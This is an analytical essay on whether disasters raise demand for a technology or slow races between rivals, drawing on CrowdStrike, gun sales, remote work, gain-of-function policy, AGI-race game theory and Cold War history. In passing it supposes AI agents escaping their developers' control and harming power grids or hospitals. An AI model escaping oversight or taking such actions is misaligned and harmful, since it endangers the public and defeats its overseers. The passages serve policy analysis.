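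The outage does not seem to have raised demand for CrowdStrike's products. New business dipped for perhaps a year, until a greater fear, about AI, outweighed the outage's effect. When growth returned, the company's executives did not attribute it to the outage. George Kurtz, the chief executive, said "the Mythos moment", a reference to an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, had convinced customers that AI needs security. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Okta shares jump on second-quarter beats and raised outlooks* (2026) reported that executives at both companies pointed to the AI agents their customers were installing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed the latest jump to customers moving more of their security to CrowdStrike.

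CrowdStrike's customers had good reasons to stay. They still needed protection from hackers, and a company that removed CrowdStrike's program would have been exposed until it installed another. Switching also takes months, and the replacement could have had a bad update too. Most importantly, CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the file that had caused the crash and change how they tested the next one. Victims of an AI that had escaped its owner's control would share the first two reasons, but they would share the third only if AI companies had learned by then to find the fault in a model that misbehaves.

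Retention can also be high because customers find it hard to leave, even if they are dissatisfied. The outage was so widespread because so many organisations ran the same program with deep access to their computers. Two years later the supplier is larger, its typical customer depends on it for more, and it is buying another supplier with which it already shares 2,000 customers.

### Guns after Sandy Hook and San Bernardino

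Guns fit the pattern more closely than security software does, because frightened people buy the same kind of weapon that was used in the shooting. Gun purchases are also easier to count, since American dealers must run a background check on most customers.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and Accidental Deaths*, compared background checks in the following months with the usual pattern and estimated that Americans bought about 3 million extra guns. Internet searches about buying guns rose at the same time.

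Studdert and colleagues (2017), in *Handgun Acquisitions in California After Two Mass Shootings*, had better data on individual buyers because California records handgun purchases. They used the pattern of purchases since 2007 to predict how many handguns Californians would otherwise have bought in the six weeks after Newtown and in the six weeks after the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, in which a married couple killed 14 people. Actual purchases exceeded the prediction by 25,705 handguns (53 percent) after Newtown and by 27,413 (41 percent) after San Bernardino. The second percentage was smaller because ordinary sales had grown in the meantime.

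Both surges were short, and each accounted for less than a tenth of the handguns Californians acquired in a year. Some buyers may only have bought earlier than planned, like the households that stockpiled light bulbs. But purchases rose strongly among people with no record of having bought a handgun before, and many of them may never have bought one without the shooting. Guns last for decades, so even a brief increase in new owners can have a long-term effect.

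People rush to buy guns after a shooting either because they want to protect themselves or because they expect new laws to make guns harder to get. The two motives should produce somewhat different geographic patterns. After the San Bernardino shooting, for example, fear of another attack would give people nearby more reason to buy than people in San Francisco, whereas a new state law would affect both groups equally.

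The California data suggest that buyers feared both violence and a ban. After the San Bernardino shooting, handgun purchases rose 85 percent in the city and adjacent neighbourhoods, and 35 percent in the rest of the state. San Bernardino was no more likely than the rest of the state to face new restrictions, so the extra 50 percentage points probably reflect fear of violence. The 35 percent rise is harder to interpret, because buyers elsewhere in the state might have feared either gunmen or a ban.

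Purchases after the Newtown shooting suggest that buyers were responding more to the prospect of restrictions than to fear of attack. Purchases in California rose by a larger percentage after Newtown than after San Bernardino, even though Newtown is on the other side of the country and the shooting there made almost no difference to a Californian's chance of being attacked. Newtown also led to a national push for new gun laws, which would have given distant buyers a reason to hurry. This evidence is only suggestive, since the murder of 20 small children may have frightened parents everywhere, regardless of the actual risk. A buyer can also have both motives, and background checks don't record why someone wants a gun.

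After an AI disaster, demand driven by fear of restrictions should peak before the rules arrive and fall once people know what the rules are. It should go mainly to open-weight models, because nobody can take them back. Demand for self-protection should last as long as people feel threatened, and should be strongest in the industries or regions that the disaster hit.

Levine and McKnight estimated that about 60 more people, including about 20 children, died in accidental shootings in the same months than would have otherwise. Accidental deaths rose more in states where gun sales had risen more, which supports the idea that the extra guns were responsible rather than some other change that winter. Some of the deaths may have involved guns that people already owned, since searches about cleaning guns also rose and guns are more dangerous when taken out of storage.

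Sixty accidental deaths among 3 million extra guns is one for every 50,000, so almost all the buyers came to no harm in those months and had little reason to regret the purchase. But the accidents killed more than twice as many people as the gunman had killed at the school. Defensive AI could also cause accidental harm. A security agent needs wide access to the network it protects, as CrowdStrike's program did, so a fault in it would damage that network from the inside.

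## Digital services after COVID-19, and pathogen research after two biological crises

Californians' rush to buy handguns after a mass shooting lasted a few weeks. COVID-19 kept people away from offices and shops for much longer, so they had time to form new habits. Digital services did not help cause the pandemic, so their growth can show how long crisis demand lasts, but not whether people would keep using a technology that had hurt them. Research on dangerous pathogens is a better test of that. The FBI concluded that the anthrax that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a laboratory doing such research, and some US agencies believe COVID-19 came from another.

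### Working from home

*SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a monthly online survey that Americans worked about 26 percent of their paid days at home in July 2026. SQ Magazine put the share at 7 percent in 2019, and Outsource Accelerator reported a peak above 60 percent. By these figures, the share rose by at least 53 percentage points, and about 19 points of that rise, or just over a third, remained six years later. Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting increase to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate.

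The survey breaks the figures down by education:

| Share of full paid days worked at home | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 (part of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| One to three years of college | 39.0% | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| Four-year degree | 54.5% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 59.0% | 36.0% | 32.7% |

Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as stabilising since about 2023. This slightly overstates the stability for people with degrees, whose share has fallen by three or four points since then. Census figures reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Despite return-to-office-crackdowns, remote work is alive and well*, show a similarly slow decline. Nearly 22 percent of workers did at least some of their work at home in 2025, down one point from 2024.

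The size of the lasting increase is disputed. *How Many People Work From Home?* (Decker, 2026) compared the online survey, which gave 28.7 percent at the time, with two government surveys that rely on interviews. The American Time Use Survey gave 19.8 percent of days, and the Current Population Survey gave 14.3 percent of hours. People who answer online surveys may be more likely to have jobs they can do on a computer, and Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may reach too many people who are comfortable with technology.

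The pre-pandemic figure comes from the time-use survey, so comparing it with today's online survey mixes two methods. In the time-use survey alone, the share rose from about 7 to about 20 percent, a lasting increase of 13 points instead of 19. That would equal roughly 27 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate, instead of 40. Even so, the share nearly tripled and has stayed high long after the danger passed.

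### Online shopping

Online shopping also jumped, but much less of the increase lasted. According to the US Census Bureau, online sales rose from about 11 percent of retail sales at the end of 2019 to about 16 percent in the spring of 2020. The share dropped below 15 percent as shops reopened and did not return to 16 percent until about 2024. Before the pandemic it had been rising by roughly one point a year, so the 2024 share was about what the earlier trend would have produced.

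Economists from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Harvard and Mastercard found much the same when they studied spending in 47 economies. The online share of spending rose from 10.3 percent in 2019 to 14.9 percent at the peak, then fell to 12.2 percent in 2021. That was only 0.6 percentage points above the pre-pandemic trend, or about one extra year of growth. Shops and restaurants kept more of the gain than other businesses. The jump was larger in countries where people already spent a lot online, so the pandemic widened the gap between countries.

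Businesses had expected a far larger lasting shift to digital services. In October 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey reported, from a survey of executives, that companies had advanced by three to four years in dealing digitally with customers and suppliers, and by seven years in the share of their products that were digital. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, expanded on the assumption that the move to online shopping had jumped ahead by five or even ten years. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, admitted that the bet had failed and cut about a tenth of the staff.

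McKinsey asked companies what they were offering at a time when customers had little choice. A similar survey of hospitals or banks a few months after an AI disaster would probably overestimate lasting demand for AI in the same way.

### Why remote work lasted better

Before 2020, almost anyone with a phone could already order things online, and people who still went to shops mostly did so because they preferred to. The pandemic closed shops for a while but didn't change that preference, so many of these customers went back when the shops reopened.

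Working from home was different because few employees could try it on their own. They needed a manager's permission and colleagues willing to meet by video. The pandemic made whole companies try it at once, so they bought the equipment, learned to use it and found that much of the work still got done. Many employees then wanted to keep doing so. Those who have worked from home since 2020 would like about half a day more at home each week than they get, according to Barrero and colleagues. Outsource Accelerator reported that nearly half of employees who split their time between home and office would look for another job or quit if their employer ordered them back full time.

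Companies have also reorganised in ways that are hard to undo. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed college-educated Americans and found that they spend about half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone, mainly because their teammates work in other cities or fully remotely. A company that has hired people all over the country can order them into its offices, but it can't bring a team together in one office without moving or replacing people.

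This suggests that emergency demand for AI is more likely to last where AI has replaced staff than where it has worked alongside them. A hospital that runs an AI security agent alongside its own staff during a wave of attacks can switch the agent off afterwards. If it has let the staff go, or hired none for two years, it will find the agent much harder to give up, even if it has come to think poorly of the technology.

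### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attacks of 11 September had taken place only weeks earlier, and many people suspected foreign terrorists. According to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis, President George W. Bush's government started or expanded several programmes against bioterrorism, ranging from tighter control of dangerous pathogens to faster development of drugs and vaccines.

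The infectious-disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, increased its spending on biodefence research from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.6 billion a year by the middle of the decade. High-containment laboratories, where scientists wear respirators or sealed suits to work with dangerous microbes, also multiplied. The number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens rose from about 400 in 2004 to about 1,500 by 2010.

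In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sender of the anthrax letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators thought he may have wanted to revive interest in his struggling work on anthrax vaccines. If they were right, he created a crisis to raise demand for the technology he used to cause it, and demand did rise.

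The National Research Council, which reviewed the science behind the investigation, concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found that the link to a flask in Ivins's care was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. These findings leave real doubt about whether the spores came from that flask and whether Ivins was responsible. There is less doubt that a laboratory was involved, because the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which several laboratories used for research.

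Biodefence research was therefore probably implicated, and spending on it rose far above its earlier trend. It is less clear how much of the rise was due to the letters, because the government would have spent more on defence against terrorists after 11 September anyway. Congress had paid for much of the expansion by the time the FBI named Ivins, and thought it was buying protection from foreign enemies. Seven years after the letters, it learned that the anthrax had probably come from a laboratory much like the ones it was funding. If an AI disaster took as long to trace, spending on the technology at fault could likewise rise before its role was known.

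The new laboratories added to the danger as well as the defence. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that no agency was in charge of the expansion, so nobody was assessing the total risk. Each new laboratory employs more people who could make a mistake or deliberately misuse a pathogen, as the FBI believes Ivins did. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* cites a count of more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections in the first two decades of this century, eight of them fatal.

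### The laboratories built after SARS

China also responded to the SARS outbreak of 2002 by building several high-containment laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*. They write that, on a generous reading, the institute's gain-of-function experiments were meant to prevent another SARS. The United States funded some of the institute's research, although staff at several Asian laboratories had already caught infections at work.

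Nobody has established that the COVID-19 virus escaped from that institute, but if it did, protective demand created by one epidemic led to a far worse one. The New Atlantis notes that most scientists still think the virus probably jumped from animals to people, while several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. If the scientists are right, the institute was studying the right threat but didn't stop it. Building more laboratories after COVID-19 would be a sensible investment if the virus came from animals but a reckless one if it leaked from a laboratory, and a government making that decision may never find out which happened.

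### From a pause to a ban

The argument over gain-of-function research began long before COVID-19. In 2012 two teams with NIH funding published experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which had infected about 600 people since 1997 and reportedly killed more than half of them. One team combined a mutated H5N1 gene with genes from the flu that caused the 2009 pandemic. The other passed a modified H5N1 virus from ferret to ferret. Both produced viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air, and the second team's virus needed as few as five mutations to do so.

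Scientists still disagree about whether the results were worth the risk. The virologist Troy Sutton told Undark that researchers now check new strains of H5N1 for mutations in the protein where both teams had found them, and that viruses with those mutations get priority for vaccines. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that viruses in the wild will evolve the same way as those in a laboratory. He also said the experiments had provided nothing new for developing countermeasures in people.

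In 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents unconnected with these experiments, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and returned to reviewing projects. When COVID-19 revived the controversy, Senator Roger Marshall introduced a bill to restrict the research, and several states took similar steps. In May 2024, the White House issued a new policy intended to balance benefits against risks. Under the policy, NIH planned not to fund the most worrying kinds of research in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, but elsewhere the policy relied mainly on closer review.

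That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and COGR, an association of research institutions, was urging its members to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order pausing dangerous gain-of-function research and calling for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. On 7 May, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work. In June, NIH said it would end its support for the research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, suspend it everywhere else and consider no exceptions.

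The suspension covered more than the experiments that had caused the controversy. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute cut the list of suspect projects to those they thought met the definition, but the agency's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a pause, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

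The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

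In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the policy bans only funding, and it says that stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. It also allows quick reviews in a public health emergency and work on essential medical products, so a new pandemic could loosen the rules when people were most frightened.

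Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it, 虎嗅网 reported. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believed its purpose was to discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in facilities and training to make the research safe. This is the familiar argument that the response to a dangerous technology should be more and better versions of it, but this time the government was not persuaded.

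Federal agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the ban. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as upcoming and the suspect NIH projects as paused. NIH had published its guidance on a different precaution three days earlier. Starting in July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

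### Whether a late restriction counts

Soares's claim that even COVID-19 had not produced a ban on gain-of-function research was correct when he made it in October 2022. It now needs revising, because in 2025 a US president signed an order against the research in his fourth month in office. The order affects an important part of the field, since researchers with US affiliations had contributed about half of the published gain-of-function studies, according to a review cited by Undark. The pandemic is by far the most likely reason for the order, as few people outside the field had heard of gain-of-function research before 2020.

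But the people who imposed the ban gave up little. Experiments likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus are rare, and NIH told Undark in late 2024 that it was funding none. This fits Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban when few people want them, so the ban is weak evidence of how governments would treat AI.

The timing also suggests that a bigger disaster does not necessarily bring a faster response. Laboratory accidents in 2014 that caused no outbreak led to a pause within months, whereas a pandemic that killed about 27 million people, by The New Atlantis's figure, led to another pause only after five years. Attribution probably explains much of the difference. The 2014 accidents happened in American government laboratories, which acknowledged them. In 2020 the suspected laboratory was in China, the Chinese government did not cooperate, and leading scientists dismissed the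 suspicion as a conspiracy theory. If so, a small AI incident that the developer acknowledges could bring restrictions sooner than a catastrophe of uncertain origin.

Even after the laboratory-leak theory became respectable in 2021, the response depended on who held power. President Biden's administration chose closer review and President Trump's chose a ban, though both were responding to the same pandemic and the origin of the virus remained unresolved. American opinion about that origin now follows party lines, so a later president might well reverse the ban, and the policy requires a review at least every four years. A crisis can evidently remain a political issue for years before people who blame the technology win an election and restrict it.

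Five years may have been soon enough for pathogen research, since no second pandemic came in the meantime, but it would be a very long wait for AI. The period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2026 is only about four years.

The pandemic did change something, so a strong version of Soares's claim is wrong. But after one of the deadliest events in a century, one government took five years to stop funding a kind of research that it already funded very little. A weaker version of the claim is therefore still worrying for anyone who hopes that a disaster will restrain AI.

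### The exemption for computer models

Under the 2026 policy, scientists may still use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no entity of concern. The policy's ban applies if they propose to make the agent. The White House will set up a group to monitor progress in research that combines biology with AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose this over a ban on funding.

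A respectable argument supports the exemption. DiEuliis and Giordano suggested in 2022 that machine learning could predict which mutations would let an animal virus infect people, so scientists would have less need to create the virus. A prediction can't infect a laboratory worker, but they also warned that hackers might break into the databases and misuse the stolen data.

Under the Trump administration, a virologist who can no longer get a federal grant to make a flu virus more contagious can still get one to build an AI model that predicts how to do it. The same administration has revived biosecurity work that it had earlier cut, because officials fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

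## Whether a disaster slows a race between rivals

When the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research, it had little reason to fear that a rival would gain power by continuing. That fear would be much stronger for a government that halted frontier AI after a disaster. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask whether a disaster could ever be bad enough to outweigh it. Their answers conflict, largely because they make different assumptions about whether the rivals can stop together.

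### Why a worse disaster may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, describes two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. A simple version of the model needs four quantities:

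- V is what AGI is worth to the leader if it works as intended.
- S is what the follower gets in that case.
- π is the probability that it works as intended.
- D is what each country loses if it doesn't.

The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D and the follower's is πS − (1 − π)D. Both lose the same amount, D, in a disaster, because an AGI out of control would not be confined to one country. The gain from going first is the difference between the two payoffs, π(V − S), which does not depend on D.

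Suppose V is 100, S is 0 and π is 0.8. The last column of the table below also shows what happens if the leader thinks its rival's AGI would have only a 0.7 chance of working.

| Cost of the disaster (D) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from going first | Gain if the rival seems less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | −10 | 80 | 85 |
| 500 | −20 | −100 | 80 | 130 |

When D is 500, the leader expects to lose 20 by deploying, but the follower expects to lose 100. A country that is sure its rival is about to deploy would therefore still rather deploy first.

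The full equations give the same result. Tan gives the follower a share s of the prize V and the leader a deployment cost I. The leader then expects (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects sπV − (1 − π)D. The difference is (1 − 2s)πV − I, which again contains no D. If s and I are both zero, the difference is πV, the same 80 as in the table.

If the cost I is 10, a country that fears its rival will deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than 12.5, whatever the size of the disaster. If it only had to weigh its own gains and losses, it would wait until the prize was worth 25 with D at 50, or 137.5 with D at 500. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait longer still, until the prize was worth 262.5 with D at 500.

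According to Tan, nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem because a country that refrains from striking first survives. Its payoff is roughly zero instead of −100, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect either side from the other's mistake.

This is why he expects warning shots to fail. Suppose an AI system cuts off power to hospitals to balance the load on an electricity grid. Both countries may conclude that a worse failure would do more harm than they had thought, but that only raises D, which doesn't affect the gain from going first.

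However, a warning shot could also change π, which does matter. If deploying costs 50, the gain from going first is 30 when AGI has a 0.8 chance of working and −10 when it has a 0.4 chance. So even in Tan's model, a disaster could slow the race if it convinced both governments that nobody knows how to control these systems and if the cost of deployment was high. A disaster that people blamed on one careless company would slow it much less.

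### When each side trusts itself more

More worryingly, a country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" (last column of the table). The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of success. At a difference of 0.1, it is 5 when D is 50 and 50 when D is 500. Because the premium grows with D, the country that most fears a disaster may be in the greatest hurry.

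Tan finds the same reasoning among AI companies, whose leaders have justified joining the race by saying they care more about safety than their rivals do. Both sides in a race can believe this, though at most one is right, and an accident may strengthen the belief on each side. American officials could easily conclude from an accident in China that the United States must win, and Chinese officials could conclude from an accident in California that China must.

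In principle, the premium can be negative. A country that had just caused a disaster might decide that its rival was more competent. A larger D would then give it a reason to let the rival lead, though its government would be unlikely to announce this.

### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan proposes changing what the leader stands to gain or lose, for example through private liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would have to set aside a large sum with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. It would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The cost doesn't cancel out because only the leader pays it.

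To make the leader as cautious as the planner who counts both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be 2D. If D is 500, that is 1,000, ten times the value of the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin, and thinks the rule suits disasters people would survive. A smaller deposit would still help. In his equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI fails, but in his text, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it, whatever happens next. Under the stricter rule, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect as the 1,000, because a leader who deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it.

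The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half of V, going first would bring no advantage. With a deployment cost of 10, making the rivals as cautious as the planner requires giving the follower a third of V when D is 50 and about 48 percent when D is 500. A treaty could set this share in advance through a windfall clause.

Both remedies need somebody to enforce them. A national regulator could collect deposits from companies in its own country, so the liability rule might work well between two American developers, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. The windfall clause is weakest in the case it is meant for, because a country that AGI had made all-powerful could keep the prize.

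### If both sides could stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which restraint looks more achievable. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing the risks. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c.

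A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost c is larger than this gain, because neither country can then do better by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 30, so restraint can hold if c is 50 but not if it is 20.

So the size of the danger matters, but it is not enough on its own. Mutual acceleration also remains stable however large c becomes, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always want to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification, ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

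Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. His argument depends mostly on that assumption. His follower always suffers the consequences of someone else's deployment, and he never compares deploying first with nobody deploying.

Adding that option to his example changes the result. The table below assumes that D is 500, a joint halt leaves both countries at zero, and each has an even chance of winning if both rush. The first number in each cell is country A's expected result.

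| | B halts | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| A rushes | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

With D at 500, A should rush if B rushes, as Tan says. But if B halts, A should halt too, because rushing would lose it 20 and halting would lose it nothing. With D at only 50, A would gain 70 by rushing while B halted, so an agreement to halt would not last unless somebody enforced it. Halting becomes A's better response to a halt once D passes 400. A disaster that raised both governments' estimates of D from 50 to 500 would not stop the race by itself, but it would make each side want to keep an agreement it had previously wanted to break.

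The two sides also need to trust each other less when the disaster is worse. In this example, A should halt if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. If D were 1,000, a one-in-four chance of B halting would be enough.

A country would still need some way to become even two-thirds sure. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would help for a time, because a country that knew its rival was years from AGI could take the time to be careful. He expects this caution to end as the technology gets closer, when a country that can see it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has. Abraham and colleagues find something compatible in a version of their model that runs over many rounds, where restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A disaster late in the race would therefore leave less room for agreement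 than an early one, even if it frightened people more.

Rivals may not believe each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing AI labs that each have private evidence about the danger. Each suspects the other of exaggerating to slow its rival down, so even a compelling warning can fail to make them act together. A public disaster is harder to dismiss as a trick, although outsiders may still rely on the responsible company to explain what went wrong.

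A disaster could also slow the race even if the rivals don't trust each other. Abraham and colleagues mention that a country which accelerated might have minor accidents, and that the public backlash could stall its progress. Rushing would then no longer be the best way to win. A government that remembered how reactor building slowed in democracies after Chernobyl might take this risk seriously.

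### How bad it is to come second

The models' results also depend on what share the follower gets. Tan assumes AGI would let the winner dominate everything, so the follower's share is about zero. If the share were 40 percent, the gain from going first in his example would fall from 80 to 16, and a modest downside to deployment would outweigh it.

Sam Roggeveen, an Australian security analyst, argues that whether AI is a race depends on two judgements. One is whether AI will be a "super weapon" that matters more than nuclear weapons. The other is whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or competing for advantage, as in the Cold War. So far, coming second in AI has been far from fatal. Developers of open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders, and their customers have benefited from the leaders' work. This could change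 if the leading AI began to improve itself faster than anyone could copy it, which is what believers in a winner-takes-all race expect.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. They assume that a racing state which wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and that a pausing state takes every precaution. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Their formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched states, with moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence:

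| | Pausing pays if the rival also pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | cost above 0.8 | cost above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30 percent smaller | cost above 0.2 | cost above 1.2 |

The right-hand column contradicts both of the other models, in which nobody should hold back alone. This model differs because it defines a pause oddly. A state that pauses while its rival races still has about a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and if it does, the result is safe. That describes a very careful competitor better than a state that has stopped. If pausing meant giving up the race, as a moratorium normally would, the case for pausing alone would be much weaker.

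The model is more useful when the rivals are unequal. If one state is well ahead and a catastrophe would do moderate harm, the leader may prefer to pause while the trailing state sees its only chance to catch up. A disaster at an American company could lead to this if the United States were ahead at the time, and American officials who foresaw it would be reluctant to pause.

Roussel and colleagues think that states are moving towards the thresholds. They cite public letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Two of the team's seven members belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Tan noted that, over much the same period, the race between the United States and China sped up just as experts were raising the alarm.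 Governments came to see AI as more dangerous and still built it faster, which suggests either that the fear has not reached the threshold or that neither side believes the other would stop.

### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the United States responded by spending far more on science. The next year Congress created the space agency NASA and a programme of student loans, fellowships and science teaching. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959 and nearly $500 million by 1968, according to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*. By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to the Science History Institute.

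Some of this would have happened anyway. Mazuzan, the foundation's historian, notes that before the launch its budget had already grown substantially and scientists were worried about Soviet competition. A few months before Sputnik, the foundation had recommended federal money for university laboratories. The baby boom, which filled the universities in the 1960s, also contributed a lot to the later growth. But without the satellite, it is hard to explain why the budget more than tripled in one year. NASA (2023) adds that the blow to American prestige united groups that had been working separately on space, defence and arms control.

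Sputnik shows how quickly fear of a rival can increase funding, but it was not a disaster, since the satellite worked and hurt nobody. It alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States, and they concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead. The launch gave them no reason to think that rockets endangered the country that owned them. The closest AI equivalent would be a Chinese model that suddenly outperformed every American one.

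Some AI disasters would show both that a system is powerful and that it is hard to control. If an AI agent escaped from its developer and shut down a foreign power grid, other countries would learn that the developer had built an agent able to do this and couldn't control it. The economist Rogoff (2026), in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, thinks Washington and Beijing should take the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of hazards that no country can contain. But a general who read the same news might want to know how soon his own side could have such an agent.

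### After the Cuban missile crisis

Five years after Sputnik, the Cuban missile crisis led the same two rivals to cooperate. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, an account by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the crisis led the two governments to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", so that they would not misread each other again. It also led them to reconsider the arms race and take the first steps towards a treaty banning nuclear tests.

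The United States and the Soviet Union had been trying to agree on a test ban since 1958. The main obstacle was detecting underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, an American negotiator says his side would accept no plan without on-site inspection. Soviet leaders thought inspectors would be spies. In 1962, with the talks stuck, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

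*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how the Cuban missile crisis eased the deadlock over a nuclear test ban but did not end it. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer and proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space without sending inspectors, so negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

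The crisis was enough to make the rivals agree on what they could already check, but not to make either side accept more intrusive checks. The negotiators could also draw on five years of earlier proposals, including a 1961 proposal by Kennedy and the British prime minister for a ban on atmospheric tests. Protests in many countries against radioactive fallout put further pressure on them.

The near-disaster led to a treaty that greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the development of nuclear weapons, because testing moved underground and continued there for three decades. To win his military chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that much of the public pressure for a complete ban ended once the visible explosions had stopped.

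Deterrence also protected the nuclear rivals while they negotiated. If Tan is right that an AGI could win outright, a government that held back would depend entirely on its rival to do the same.

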